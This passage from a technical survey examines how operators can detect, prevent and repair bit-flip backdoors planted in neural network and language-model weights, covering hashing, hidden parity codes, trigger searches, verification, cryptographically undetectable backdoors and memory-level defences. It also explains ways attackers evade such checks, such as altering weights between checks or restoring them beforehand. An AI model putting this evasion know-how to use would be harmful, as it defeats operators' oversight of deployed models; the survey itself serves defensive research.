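with α between 0.6 and 1.4. When a damaged block is the cause of the model's errors, amplifying it makes the errors much worse and weakening it reduces them. Blocks with an unusually large total change in loss are the suspects.

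Karamat and colleagues tested both versions on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each version found the right block in every reported case. With a reference copy, the operator can replace the damaged weights and restore the original accuracy. Without one, BitFlipScope can only remove the damaged block's contribution. On MMLU, this raised the smaller model's accuracy from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the flip. The larger model's accuracy rose from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69% originally.

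These flips were easy to find because they were catastrophic. A selective backdoor barely changes the loss on ordinary inputs, so amplifying the altered block probably wouldn't expose it. The method also wouldn't examine the last layer, where TFL flips its bits, because that layer isn't part of a block. Even with a reference copy, the first step could miss a change that leaves the numbers nearly the same on the test inputs. The operator could avoid this by hashing every table of weights from the start. Karamat and colleagues object that comparing whole models is often impractical because reading and moving a reference copy takes too long, but an operator who has stored the clean hashes doesn't need to move the copy.

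### Parity hidden inside the weights

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, published in November 2026, combine detection with repair and need no extra memory. They use an error-correcting code, as ECC memory does, but store the check bits, called parity bits, inside the model's own weights. The method has four main steps:

1. Flip random bits in each layer of an 8-bit model to find out which layers are fragile.
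2. Compute parity bits for the highest three to five bits of every weight in the fragile layers.
3. Hide the parity in the low-order bits of weights in the other layers, where small changes do little harm.
4. Use a secret key to decide how to hide the parity and which weights share a codeword, the unit that the code protects together.

In the simplest version, the owner uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bits z. To hide a parity bit β, the owner writes β ⊕ z into the lowest bit of a weight. Applying ⊕ with the same z recovers β, but someone without the key sees only random-looking bits. When the program reads the weights, it recovers the parity bits and uses them to correct any damaged bits in the protected layers.

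The strongest code tested groups the four highest bits of each of 12 weights into one codeword and can correct any 12 wrong bits. Each codeword contains only 12 top bits, one per weight, so an attacker who flips only top bits can never defeat the code. Strong protection requires a lot of parity, though. If SANAI protects three bits per weight, each protected weight needs 5.5 parity bits, and each unprotected weight has room for five. SANAI can then protect at most about 48% of the weights, unless it stores some of the parity in the protected layers themselves.

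The results against T-BFA, an attack that makes a network misclassify inputs from one class as another, are the most relevant to backdoors. SANAI reduced the attack success rate from 95.7% to 4.9% for one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and from 93% and 94% to zero for two pairs in CIFAR-100. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the average success rate over 132 pairs fell from about 98% to about 8%. T-BFA put 97% of its bit flips in the last layer, which SANAI protected. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes, since even an unaltered network sometimes confuses similar classes.

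SANAI's limited coverage is a more serious weakness than its code. It protected only 10% of a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, so a sabotage attack with 500 flips left the network at 1.5% accuracy even though SANAI corrected every protected weight. In the tests on language models, Rahaman and colleagues left the last layer unprotected. SANAI raised the MMLU score of a Llama model damaged by SilentStriker from 37% back to 70%, but it couldn't correct TFL's flips in that configuration. SANAI also works only on quantised models, so it doesn't cover OneFlip's floating-point change.

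SANAI is designed for an attacker who may know the weights and the method but not the key. Such an attacker can't tell which weights share a codeword and so can't concentrate enough flips in one. On a small language model, SANAI corrected up to 1,300 errors introduced by an attacker without the key. An attacker with the key can overload codewords again, though Rahaman and colleagues found that each error then did less damage than it would without the shuffling. Overloading the same code would take 13 wrong bits in one codeword, so a backdoor that needs only one altered weight would be much harder to insert, but not impossible. Rahaman and colleagues don't present the key as a cryptographic guarantee.

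SANAI's main results also assume that faults occur only in the protected layers, not in the hidden parity. When random errors affected both, at a rate of 12% of all bits, a CIFAR-10 classifier was still 89% accurate, compared with 93% when the parity was intact and 11% without protection.

Rahaman and colleagues also designed a checker that could be built into an AI chip. It examines the weights each time the chip reads them, so there is no gap between checks. In their simulations, it detected all single-bit flips, added 0.41% to the chip's area and caused no delay. It raises an alarm but leaves the repair to software.

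### Protecting the reference copy

A check is unreliable if an attacker can also alter the data it compares the weights against. RADAR and HASHTAG therefore keep their signatures in memory on the processor chip, which Rowhammer can't reach. NeuroPots uses a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from other software. This is practical because the signatures are small.

Even a hash in ordinary memory is fairly safe from Rowhammer. A random flip in the hash only causes a false alarm. To hide a change, the attacker would have to alter the stored value to match the new weights. That would take about 128 specific flips for SHA-256, about four for HASHTAG and one or two for RADAR. But an attacker who can write freely to memory, as *GPUBreach* achieved on a graphics card, could replace the stored value or disable the program that compares it. SANAI's key would be no safer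 if stored in the same memory. Keeping the hash on another machine helps only if the machine under test reports its hash correctly.

Altered weights can also go undetected in the gap between checks. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that infrequent checks are enough because Rowhammer is slow, citing the 30 hours that *GPUHammer* needed for each bank of memory. But most of that time goes into finding weak cells, which the attacker can do in advance, and each flip then takes much less time. LM-Fix can remove most of this gap by holding back each answer until the check has passed. An attacker with full write access could still restore the original weights before the check and alter them again afterwards.

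### Changes that leave the weights intact

Liu and Chen point out that an attacker can also target a quantised model's scale factors, which a check of only the 8-bit weights would miss. Such a check would also miss changes to biases and other small parameters, so an operator who hashes the weights should hash all of these too.

An attacker can also change the page table so that the model reads a different block of memory, as in Deep-TROJ. Karamat and colleagues describe a similar attack that reduced the accuracy of GPT-2, an older language model, from 78% to below 5% in nine steps. The original weights are still in memory, so a checker that reads them by physical location would find no change. A checker that uses the model's page table would read the substituted block and detect the difference.

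Changes to program code are harder to cover because they can leave every weight the same, as the altered library instruction in *GPUBreach* did. *BitShield* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that existing defences against bit flips don't protect models that a compiler has turned into standalone programs. Hashing the code as well as the weights would reveal a lasting change. LM-Fix might detect one too, because its test run uses the same code, but not if the altered instruction has no effect on the test text. None of these hashes would detect LATCH's faults, which alter neither the weights nor the code.

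## Detecting the change from the model's behaviour

An operator who has neither a clean copy of the weights nor a hash of one can still study how the model behaves. Customers of a hosted model are always in this position because they see only its answers. But a good backdoor leaves ordinary answers unchanged, so a tester needs either a very large number of ordinary inputs or a method that looks for the effects of the trigger.

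### How many ordinary inputs a test needs

The obvious test is to measure accuracy and see whether it has fallen. OneFlip lowers accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points on average. Suppose the original model classifies p₁ = 87.45% of inputs correctly, like Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, and the altered model p₂ = 87.39%. If a tester measures each model on its own n independent inputs, the standard error of the difference between the two results is

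√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n ).

At the usual 5% significance level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 7.85 × 0.220 / 0.0006² ≈ 4.8 million inputs per model.

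The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. With that many images per model, the test would reliably detect only accuracy drops of about 1.3 percentage points or more. OneFlip lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just 0.01 points, and detecting a drop that small would take about 170 million images per model.

Other attacks are much easier to notice. In *Tossing in the Dark*, Wang and colleagues present Groan, an attack on models with a public first part and a private last part. It flips 48 bits on average, succeeds 89.9% of the time and lowers accuracy by an average of 3.1 points. The table applies the same formula to Groan and three other attacks.

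| Attack | Accuracy, before and after | Inputs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| OneFlip, average loss | 87.45%, 87.39% | 4.8 million |
| Groan, AlexNet | 87.70%, 86.74% | 19,000 |
| ProFlip, 8-bit ResNet-18 | 93.1%, 90.3% | 1,500 |
| ROBBIN, 8-bit ResNet-20 | 90.7%, 85.4% | 580 |

An accuracy test is therefore more useful in practice than OneFlip's figures suggest, especially since the OneFlip attack reduced accuracy much more in most tests on real memory.

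Comparing the two models' answers one by one takes far fewer inputs than comparing their accuracy. If the models disagree on a share q of inputs, the chance that they agree on all of n inputs is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, this has to equal 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

With q = 0.0006, n is about 5,000, roughly a thousandth of the earlier figure. The number is smaller because both models get the same inputs. If each model got its own sample, most of the difference in their results would come from one sample happening to be harder than the other. Even 5,000 may be more than needed, because an accuracy loss of 0.06 percentage points means that the models disagree on at least 0.06% of inputs. They will disagree on more if the flip also corrects some mistakes or replaces one wrong answer with another.

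An operator who no longer has the original weights can still compare the model's answers with the original model's saved answers to 5,000 inputs. LM-Fix makes the comparison stricter by also saving the numbers behind an answer. If the machine otherwise repeats its calculations exactly, one disagreement proves that something has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change is a backdoor or an accident.

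### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a test from 2019, searches for the backdoor itself. It assumes that a backdoor acts as a shortcut, so that a small pattern is enough to push any image into the target class, while every other class needs a larger one. For each class t, the tester looks for a mask m and a picture Δ that minimise

Σₓ ℓ((1 − m) · x + m · Δ, t) + λ‖m‖₁,

where ℓ is the loss for class t and ‖m‖₁ is the size of the mask. OneFlip builds its triggers from the same kind of mask and picture, but aims them at a single feature rather than a class.

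The tester then checks whether one mask is unusually small. They divide each mask's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances, and treat a small mask as suspicious if the result is above 2. Suppose the masks for nine classes have sizes of 40, 42, 45, 47, 50, 52, 55, 58 and 60, and the tenth has a size of 12. The median size is 48.5 and the median distance is 6.5, so the tenth class scores 36.5 / 9.6, or about 3.8. If its mask had a size of 35, it would score 1.4 and pass, even if the class had a working backdoor.

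The test can therefore miss a backdoor whose trigger is large, such as HPT's, which slightly changes the whole image. It is also unlikely to detect an attack that targets one particular image, because such an attack uses no trigger pattern. The search needs gradients, so the tester must have the weights. It runs once per class, or 1,000 times for ImageNet. The test can also raise false alarms, because some classes are naturally easy to reach even in an unaltered network.

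### Watching the model while it runs

STRIP, also from 2019, tests each input rather than the model. The operator blends the input with a number of ordinary images and looks at the model's predictions for the blends. An ordinary picture of a dog soon stops looking like a dog, so the predictions vary. If a strong trigger survives the blending, the model keeps choosing the target class. STRIP measures this with the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

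H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

averaged over the blends. With ten classes, H is 3.32 bits if the model finds all classes equally likely and about 0.11 bits if it gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally. The operator rejects inputs with unusually low entropy.

STRIP needs neither the weights nor a clean model, and it tests the running copy, so it doesn't matter when the attacker flipped the bit. But blending each input with 20 images adds 20 runs of the model. The method also depends on the trigger being stronger than the backdoor requires, because blending weakens it. In the worked example with two classes, the trigger raises the feature to 10 and the altered network needs only 3.75. If blending reduced the feature to 5, the backdoor would still work and STRIP could detect it. If blending reduced it to 3, the predictions would vary normally. A trigger that barely works is therefore harder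 to detect, though it is also less reliable for the attacker. STRIP should also miss attacks on a class or a single image, because they add no trigger.

In activation clustering, introduced in 2018, the tester takes all the inputs that the model assigns to one class, records their activations in the last layer before the output and sorts them into two groups. In a clean class, the split is usually fairly even and has no clear meaning. If the class also contains triggered inputs, these tend to form a separate group, because the trigger caused the model to assign them to the class.

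Its designers meant it for training data that contains poisoned examples. A bit-flip attack adds no such examples, so an operator would have to cluster live inputs. OneFlip's triggered images might stand out, since they share one extremely active feature. However, an attacker who uses the trigger once in a million requests leaves only one unusual point among them. If an attack changes only the last layer, the activations before it are the same as in the unaltered network, so the method could detect the trigger in use but not the altered weight.

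Accuracy by class is a simpler measure, and it works best against attacks tied to a particular class. If T-BFA makes a model misclassify every hen, accuracy on hens falls to zero, even if overall accuracy barely changes. If the model normally recognises 80% of hens, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. An operator could check all 1,000 ImageNet classes this way with 10,000 labelled pictures and would rarely get a false alarm.

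A model with a triggered backdoor still classifies clean images of every class correctly, so its accuracy on them wouldn't reveal the change. The operator could also count how often the model chooses each class, which doesn't require labels, but a few triggered inputs wouldn't noticeably change the counts. Neither measure would reveal an attack that targets a single image.

In DeepDyve, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the operator makes a compressed version of the model and checks whether the two give the same answers. A trigger made for one altered weight may not work on the smaller model, so a difference between the answers could expose it. However, two models also give different answers on some ordinary inputs, and the second model takes extra memory and computation.

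### How well detection works today

The broadest evidence comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020 and added methods for removing backdoors in a second phase from 2022. It tested competing teams' detectors on unseen models and published the results on a public leaderboard. In the programme's final report, from January 2026, Reese and colleagues call large language models an "unsolved security challenge", because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase.

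Even for smaller models, detectors that worked for images often failed for text, and adapting them took the teams considerable work.

A clean model may raise an alarm at every check if it has what Reese and colleagues call a "natural" trojan, a weakness such as a learned association between cows and grassy backgrounds. An operator could record the detector's results when the model is first loaded, such as Neural Cleanse's mask size for each class, and watch for changes. This would again be a comparison with a reference, but the reference for a ten-class model would be only ten numbers. None of the studies cited here tests this approach.

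### Do these backdoors escape the tests?

Papers on bit-flip backdoors often describe them as resistant to detection. In the OneFlip paper, Li and colleagues base this claim mainly on timing. They point out that developers run tests such as Neural Cleanse before deployment, when the weights are still clean, and conclude that OneFlip is "practically immune". They add that an attacker can flip the bit between periodic checks, and that frequent checks take processor time and memory bandwidth. Their discussion of detection includes no experiment with a detector.

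The first part of the argument is sound, since no test can find a backdoor that doesn't exist yet. The second is much weaker, because the next check examines the altered weights, so flipping the bit between checks protects the attacker only until then. Wang and colleagues make a more careful case. They accept that Neural Cleanse and similar tests could work at run time, but argue that running them every minute, for example, would add too much overhead to be practical.

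An attacker might also remove the backdoor before the next check. The same cell rarely flips back, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could make the machine reload the clean file after using the backdoor. They leave this to future work. If this worked, even a perfect periodic test could miss the attack.

Roy and colleagues point out that an auditor who suspects a backdoor could easily make the mistake of inspecting a copy of the model loaded from disk, which would be clean. The auditor has to test the running copy instead, either by sending it inputs or by reading its weights out of memory. They leave live monitoring, including activation clustering, as an open question. They also note that ROBBIN's search preserves only overall accuracy, not accuracy by class, so monitoring each class might reveal the backdoor.

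Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet models altered by SOLEFLIP, the single-flip attack on 8-bit models. For each dataset, they show the trigger the detector found for the target class beside those it found for five other classes. The triggers look alike, and Li and colleagues conclude that the test "fails to reliably detect" the backdoor.

This evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. Neural Cleanse detects backdoors by comparing mask sizes, and the supplement that shows these pictures gives neither the sizes nor the resulting scores. A mask can be much smaller than the others without looking very different, particularly if it is faint. The pictures suggest that flipping one bit doesn't create an obviously small shortcut, which makes sense for a trigger that can spread over the whole image. But they cover only one detector and only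 image classifiers.

Dong and colleagues also write that their model "can escape various detection methods", but they mean the prepared model that the attacker releases, before the final flip. Their claim doesn't show that the model would pass the same tests after the flip.

Input screening is harder for these attacks to avoid, because the attacker has to use the trigger while the screen is running. Li and colleagues concede that input filters "may pose a challenge" to OneFlip and suggest borrowing less noticeable triggers from other attacks. They don't test this, and borrowing them may be difficult because a OneFlip trigger must activate one particular feature, and a fainter trigger activates that feature less.

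### Proving that a flip cannot change an answer

Formal verification is meant to show in advance which bit flips could do harm. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which takes a quantised network and a region of inputs, such as one image and all images close to it. It tries to prove that no attack on any single weight or bias can change the network's answer anywhere in that region.

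BFAVerifier first works out which values a parameter could take after an attack. For example, a 4-bit network stores −1 as 1111, and one flip can turn it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. The method replaces the parameter with a range covering the possible values and calculates how far each output could move. If the correct class keeps the highest output across the whole range, the parameter is safe. The calculation deliberately overestimates the movement, so a parameter that fails this stage may still be safe. The method then splits the range into smaller parts and tries again. If some parameters remain unresolved, it turns the problem into an exact set of equations and inequalities, and a solver either proves that they are safe or finds a harmful flip. For 8-bit networks, the first stage was about 30 times faster than checking each possible attack separately.

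BFAVerifier solved all 2,160 tasks on Zhang and colleagues' small networks for handwritten digits, but it did not find all the networks safe. Their claim that it "successfully verifies the absence" of bit-flip attacks in all these tasks is therefore misleading. The detailed results for 8-bit networks, single flips and unmodified images cover 120 tasks. In 51 of them, BFAVerifier proved that no flip could change the answer, and in the other 69 it found one that did. In 165 tasks on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it proved the network safe in 14, found a harmful attack in 133 and ran out of time on 18.

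The small digit networks have 10 to 50 neurons per layer. On a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons and about 130,000 parameters, BFAVerifier proved 296 of 360 tasks safe, found a harmful attack in ten and failed to finish 54 within an hour. The largest network tested had about six million parameters, compared with billions in language models. The researchers ran only BFAVerifier's first stage on that network, on a sample of up to 200 parameters per layer.

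For backdoors, the choice of input region matters more than the size of the network. A proof for an ordinary image shows that no single-parameter attack can change the network's answer to that image. A triggered backdoor could still exist, because it is meant to leave the answers to ordinary images unchanged. To rule one out, the region would have to include images with the trigger, and a trigger patch changes its pixels far more than the small variations Zhang and colleagues allowed. BFAVerifier also considers attacks on only one parameter at a time, whereas ProFlip's 12 flips altered two weights. BFAVerifier only determines what an attack could do, so it cannot detect a change in a running model.

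### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are beyond the reach of any efficient test. Their attacker is a company that trains a model for a customer. Let h be a model from honest training, h′ a model from the attacker's version, and A any test that answers 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in polynomial time, the difference

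| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1] |

shrinks faster than one over any power of n, the security parameter, which sets how hard the underlying problem is. In the black-box version, the test may only send inputs to the model. In the white-box version, it receives all the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, every training procedure can be backdoored in a way that no efficient black-box test can detect. The attacker adds a second circuit to the model that treats part of each input as a digital signature. Anyone can use the circuit to check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one. When the signature is valid, the circuit replaces the model's output with the attacker's answer. In a loan application, for example, the signature could be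 in the last digits of the requested amount. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help someone without the key make new ones.

The second theorem covers tests that can see every weight, but only for a particular kind of network. The model classifies an input x by the sign of

Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where honest training draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, and with it the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that Goldwasser and colleagues assume to be hard even for quantum computers. They prove a similar result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks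 and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training method, provided that an obfuscation step, which disguises how the network works, follows it.

An operator with a clean copy of the model can detect a change by comparing hashes, even if the backdoor is otherwise undetectable. These results don't rule that out, because the test in the definition receives only the suspect model and must decide whether honest training could have produced it. A clean copy normally exists after a bit-flip attack, but not when a supplier planted the backdoor during training, in which case the theorem applies in full.

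Comparing answers may not be enough, however, so the reference must be the weights or their hash. For the signature backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The comparison on 5,000 inputs works against OneFlip only because its flip has small side effects on ordinary inputs.

A Rowhammer attacker, who flips only a few bits in a finished model, could hardly build such a backdoor. A circuit that checks signatures takes many weights, and the second construction requires control over the random numbers used in training.

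Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that data poisoning doesn't give an attacker this kind of secrecy either. If training can teach a model the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule too hard to learn can't be planted by poisoning at all. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are hard to get when the attacker rarely uses the trigger. It also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly, as in a bit-flip attack.

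## Preventing the change and repairing the model

An operator can keep attackers off the machine, hide the exact weights, stop the memory from flipping bits, or make the model less sensitive to flips. If prevention fails, the operator can reload the model.

### Separate machines and private weights

Rowhammer can alter memory only on the machine where the attacker's program runs. An operator who rents a whole machine avoids sharing it with other customers, but has to pay for the capacity they would have used. The same applies to graphics cards, because some cloud services let several customers take turns on one card.

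In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues consider both an attacker who shares a card in this way and one who runs an ordinary program on a machine with a single customer. Renting the whole machine doesn't help if the attacker's program arrives in a malicious software package or through a compromised service. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have even carried out Rowhammer attacks through JavaScript and network interfaces. A machine that holds valuable weights should therefore run as little outside code as possible.

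Li and colleagues consider the practical risk from OneFlip low because many companies keep their models confidential and the attacker's program has to run on the same physical machine as the model. Confidentiality offers no protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, so isolating the model from other programs matters more.

The operator of an open-weight model can still make the running copy differ from the published one. A logit is a sum of products, so if the operator shuffles the features of a layer and reorders the next layer's weights to match, the answers stay the same apart from rounding. But the bit that the attacker planned to flip now probably belongs to a different feature, which the trigger doesn't activate. With 512 features in random order, a given feature has a 1 in 512 chance of keeping its place. Liu and Chen report that the TrojBits study discusses a similar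 measure for a language model's word table. Shuffling adds little overhead, but it fails if the attacker can read the weights from memory, as in *GPUBreach*.

### Stopping the flip in the memory chip

Memory chips since DDR4 have a built-in defence called target row refresh. The chip looks for rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes the neighbouring rows early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have bypassed the defence on DDR4, DDR5 and graphics memory.

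The 2024 revision of the DDR5 standard, JESD79-5C, addresses this limit with per-row activation counting (PRAC). Each row stores a count of how often the chip has opened it. When a count reaches a set threshold, the chip signals the memory controller to pause and uses the time to refresh the neighbouring rows. Suppose a row starts to lose bits after its two neighbours have been opened 10,000 times in total. If each neighbour triggers a refresh before its own count reaches 5,000, the total can't reach 10,000.

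PRAC slows memory down because the chip has to update a count every time it uses a row. It also needs support from both the memory chips and the memory controller, so it can't protect older modules. Because it is a DDR5 feature, it doesn't protect weights in a graphics card's GDDR6 memory. *A Modern Large-Scale Memory Characterization Laboratory* (2026) cites an article called *DDR5 Spec Update Has All It Needs to End Rowhammer: Will It?* The doubt is reasonable, because the protection depends on a limit low enough for the weakest row, and rows tend to become more vulnerable as manufacturers shrink the cells.

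### Keeping weights off weak pages

An operator can also defend a model by mapping the memory's weak cells, as an attacker would. In the ROBBIN paper, Roy and colleagues propose that the operator do this in advance and have the operating system keep weights off every page with a known weak cell.

They tested this with ResNet-20 on module B. Clean accuracy rose from 86% to 91% in the 8-bit model and from 85% to 91% in the 32-bit model. The attack success rate fell to 62% and 49%, the same rates the trigger achieves without the flips, so the defence removed everything the flips had contributed. Protecting the memory cannot prevent the remaining successes because they don't depend on altered weights.

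The memory overhead depends on the module. If the gigabyte that Roy and colleagues mapped is typical of each eight-gigabyte module, the operator could use the following amounts of memory for weights.

| Module | Pages with weak cells | Memory left for weights |
|---|---|---|
| A (SK Hynix) | 7.1% | 7.4 GB |
| B (Micron) | 36.7% | 5.1 GB |
| C (Samsung) | 60.9% | 3.1 GB |

Programs can still keep less sensitive data on the weak pages, but a server that runs a large model has little else to put there.

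To reduce the overhead, Roy and colleagues suggest excluding only the pages with the most flips, since ROBBIN hammered no more than 130 pages. This could make OneFlip easier to carry out, because it failed on real memory mainly due to collateral flips, and the pages left in use would be those with few weak cells, which suit it best. Roy and colleagues leave to future work any tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

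The map also has to be complete, but stronger hammering reveals more weak cells. On the RTX A6000 graphics card, *GPUThor* found about 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte as *GPUHammer*. An operator relying on a map made with the older method would have excluded almost none of the cells that the newer one can flip. If the newer method's flips are spread at random, they affect about 35% of the pages. Mapping is also slow. An eight-gigabyte module would take about 100 hours at the rate Tol and colleagues reported for DDR3.

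When error correction on Nvidia's workstation cards finds damage it can't repair, the card permanently retires the affected memory row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Lin and colleagues report that the card counts as defective after nine such errors in one bank or 512 in total. Retiring rows therefore suits occasional wear, but not an attack that can flip tens of thousands of cells per gigabyte.

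### Encrypted and authenticated memory

Some server processors encrypt what they write to memory, mainly to protect customers from the cloud provider. AMD calls this SEV-SNP and Intel calls its version TDX. Encryption also makes Rowhammer less precise. The processor typically encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and if one bit of an encrypted block flips, all 16 bytes decrypt to what looks like random noise. An attacker can still choose which block to damage, but not the resulting weight values.

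Suppose the block holds four 32-bit weights. The flip randomizes each weight's exponent field, and half of the possible fields give a magnitude of at least 2, often an enormous one. All four weights stay below 2 in magnitude in only one case out of 16, so the flip will usually ruin the model rather than insert a backdoor. OneFlip requires a positive weight between 1 and 2, which a random bit pattern produces one time in 512. If the other three weights must also stay below 1 in magnitude, the chance is about one in 4,200.

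Encryption probably protects an 8-bit model against backdoors less well than it protects a floating-point model. Tampering with an encrypted block randomizes all 16 weights in it, but no 8-bit weight can become enormous. A random 8-bit integer lies between 64 and 127 a quarter of the time, so an attacker who wants to make one particular weight large has a fair chance of succeeding. The random changes to the other 15 weights may or may not reduce accuracy noticeably.

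Encryption alone doesn't let the processor detect an altered block of weights, because any block of bits decrypts to something. Detection requires authentication, in which the processor computes a short tag from the block, its address and a secret key, stores the tag, and recomputes it for comparison whenever it reads the block. With a tag of n bits, a random change goes unnoticed with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in 268 million for 28 bits. Checking every read avoids the gaps between checks that periodic hashing leaves. However, the tags take up space, and checking them takes time or extra hardware.

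A valid tag doesn't show that the data is current, since an old block with its old tag would also pass. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited this lack of "freshness" in *DDRop*, an attack disclosed in September 2026. Their small circuit board sits between a DDR5 memory module and the server and silently discards chosen writes, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly. The parts cost $159. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the board and must control the host's operating system, but the rest of the attack runs in software.

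On a TDX server, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another customer's protected virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory unencrypted. They didn't have the key for the debug setting, so they could only replace it with noise. This turned on debug mode half the time because they needed to change only one bit.

Encryption therefore doesn't reliably protect a model's weights from a dishonest cloud provider or technician. In debug mode, an attacker could read the exact weights and, because the mode also allows writing, could probably change them without Rowhammer. De Meulemeester and colleagues also forged attestation, the signed report that a remote customer uses to check what software a machine has started. A provider could use a forged report to pass off a machine running an altered model as one running the original. TDX has a stronger mode with cryptographic integrity checks,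 which blocks the debug attack but not the forged report.

Other attacks on encrypted memory cost less or need no extra hardware. Battering RAM, which Keysight (2025) describes, used a board that cost under $50 to attack servers with DDR4 memory. *Mior*, also from September 2026, presents a software-only attack in which a malicious host prevents AMD's security processor from setting up important memory protections, and can then read and modify a customer's virtual machine. AMD plans no mitigation for an earlier physical attack on DDR5, because SEV-SNP isn't meant to withstand physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

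All these attackers control the host, the hardware or both. A customer on the same server who can only use Rowhammer controls neither, so encrypting the server's memory still helps against them. But it doesn't protect weights copied to a separate graphics card.

### Changing the model

A model can also be built so that a flip has less effect. *Aegis* (2023), an early defence of this kind for image classifiers, adds small classifiers after several hidden layers. An input can leave the network at one of these exits, and the network chooses partly at random which exits to use. Flips in the last layer affect only the inputs that reach it. If one input in five reached that layer, a backdoor that otherwise always worked would succeed about 20% of the time, or more if the trigger also worked at other exits. Aegis was suited to defending against attacks such as TBT, which alter only the last layer,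 but a change in an early layer can affect every exit after it.

Liu and Chen introduced Rotated Robustness, a defence for language models, in March 2026. It is based on the fact that a few features in these models have much larger activations than the rest, so flipping a bit does the most harm in a weight that multiplies one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, flipping the top bit of one weight, which multiplied a feature with an activation of up to 141, raised perplexity from about 6 to 428,000.

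The defence mixes the features before they reach the weights. If x is the list of activations that enters a layer, W the layer's weights and Q a rotation, meaning here a matrix for which QQᵀ = I, then

xW = (xQ)(QᵀW).

The operator stores QᵀW instead of W, and the program applies Q to the activations while the model runs. The output is the same apart from rounding. For two features, the rotation turns activations a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so 6 and 0 become 4.24 and 4.24. Repeating this over d levels spreads a feature across 2ᵈ positions and divides its size at each position by 2^(d/2). In the Qwen layer, the rotation spreads the large feature over 2,048 positions, so each stored weight receives at most about 3.1 from it instead of 141. Features with small activations go through fewer levels, which saves time.

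Liu and Chen attacked eight models by searching for the most harmful bits to flip. Without a defence, perplexity exceeded 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation defence, six models stayed below 100 through all 100 flips, and the other two exceeded it after 79 and 99. Liu and Chen also calculated that an attacker who knew the whole defence would have to change between 1,906 and 12,197 bits to recreate each of three known single-bit failures, although they point out that other attacks might require fewer changes.

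On an Nvidia H200, the rotation increased storage by 0.1% to 0.6%, the time to process a prompt by 5% to 14%, and the time to produce a token by 0.5% to 10%. QuaRot, an existing rotation for compressing models, gave similar protection on five of the eight models, so some operators may already be partly protected.

All these experiments measure destructive failure, through perplexity or lower scores on ordinary tasks. Liu and Chen did not test a triggered backdoor or any other selective attack. With the rotation, changing a stored weight by Δ changes the layer's output by Δ × (x · q), where q is the corresponding column of Q, so the altered weight responds to a mixture of features. In theory, this could make a large change harder to hide, because ordinary inputs may seldom bring the mixture close to zero. But an attacker who can read the rotated weights could compute a trigger for the mixture,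 much as OneFlip does for a single feature.

The rotation also leaves some parameters unprotected, including the quantised model's scale factors, the normalisation weights and the word table that TrojBits alters.

### Reloading a clean copy

Reloading a clean file from disk undoes every bit flip, but the operator should first save the altered weights as evidence. An operator without a clean file has to use a partial repair, such as SANAI's hidden parity or BitFlipScope's removal of a damaged block.

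Reloading doesn't repair the weak cell. Li and colleagues confirmed that the same cells could flip again after a restart, so an attacker who still has access can repeat the attack with the same map. If the operator reloads the model every *T* minutes and the attacker needs *a* minutes to flip the bit again, the backdoor is in place for a fraction 1 − *a*/*T* of the time. With hourly reloading and a ten-minute attack, this is 83%. The operator therefore also has to remove the attacker's program or move the model to another machine.

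### Retraining

An operator can also train the model further, so that its weights no longer match the ones the attacker planned for. Li and colleagues trained each of their four image classifiers for five more passes through its original training data, then tried OneFlip on the retrained models.

| Images | Trigger alone, before retraining | Mean success after retraining | Highest success after retraining |
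|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.3% | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| GTSRB | 4.6% | 5.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 99.9% |
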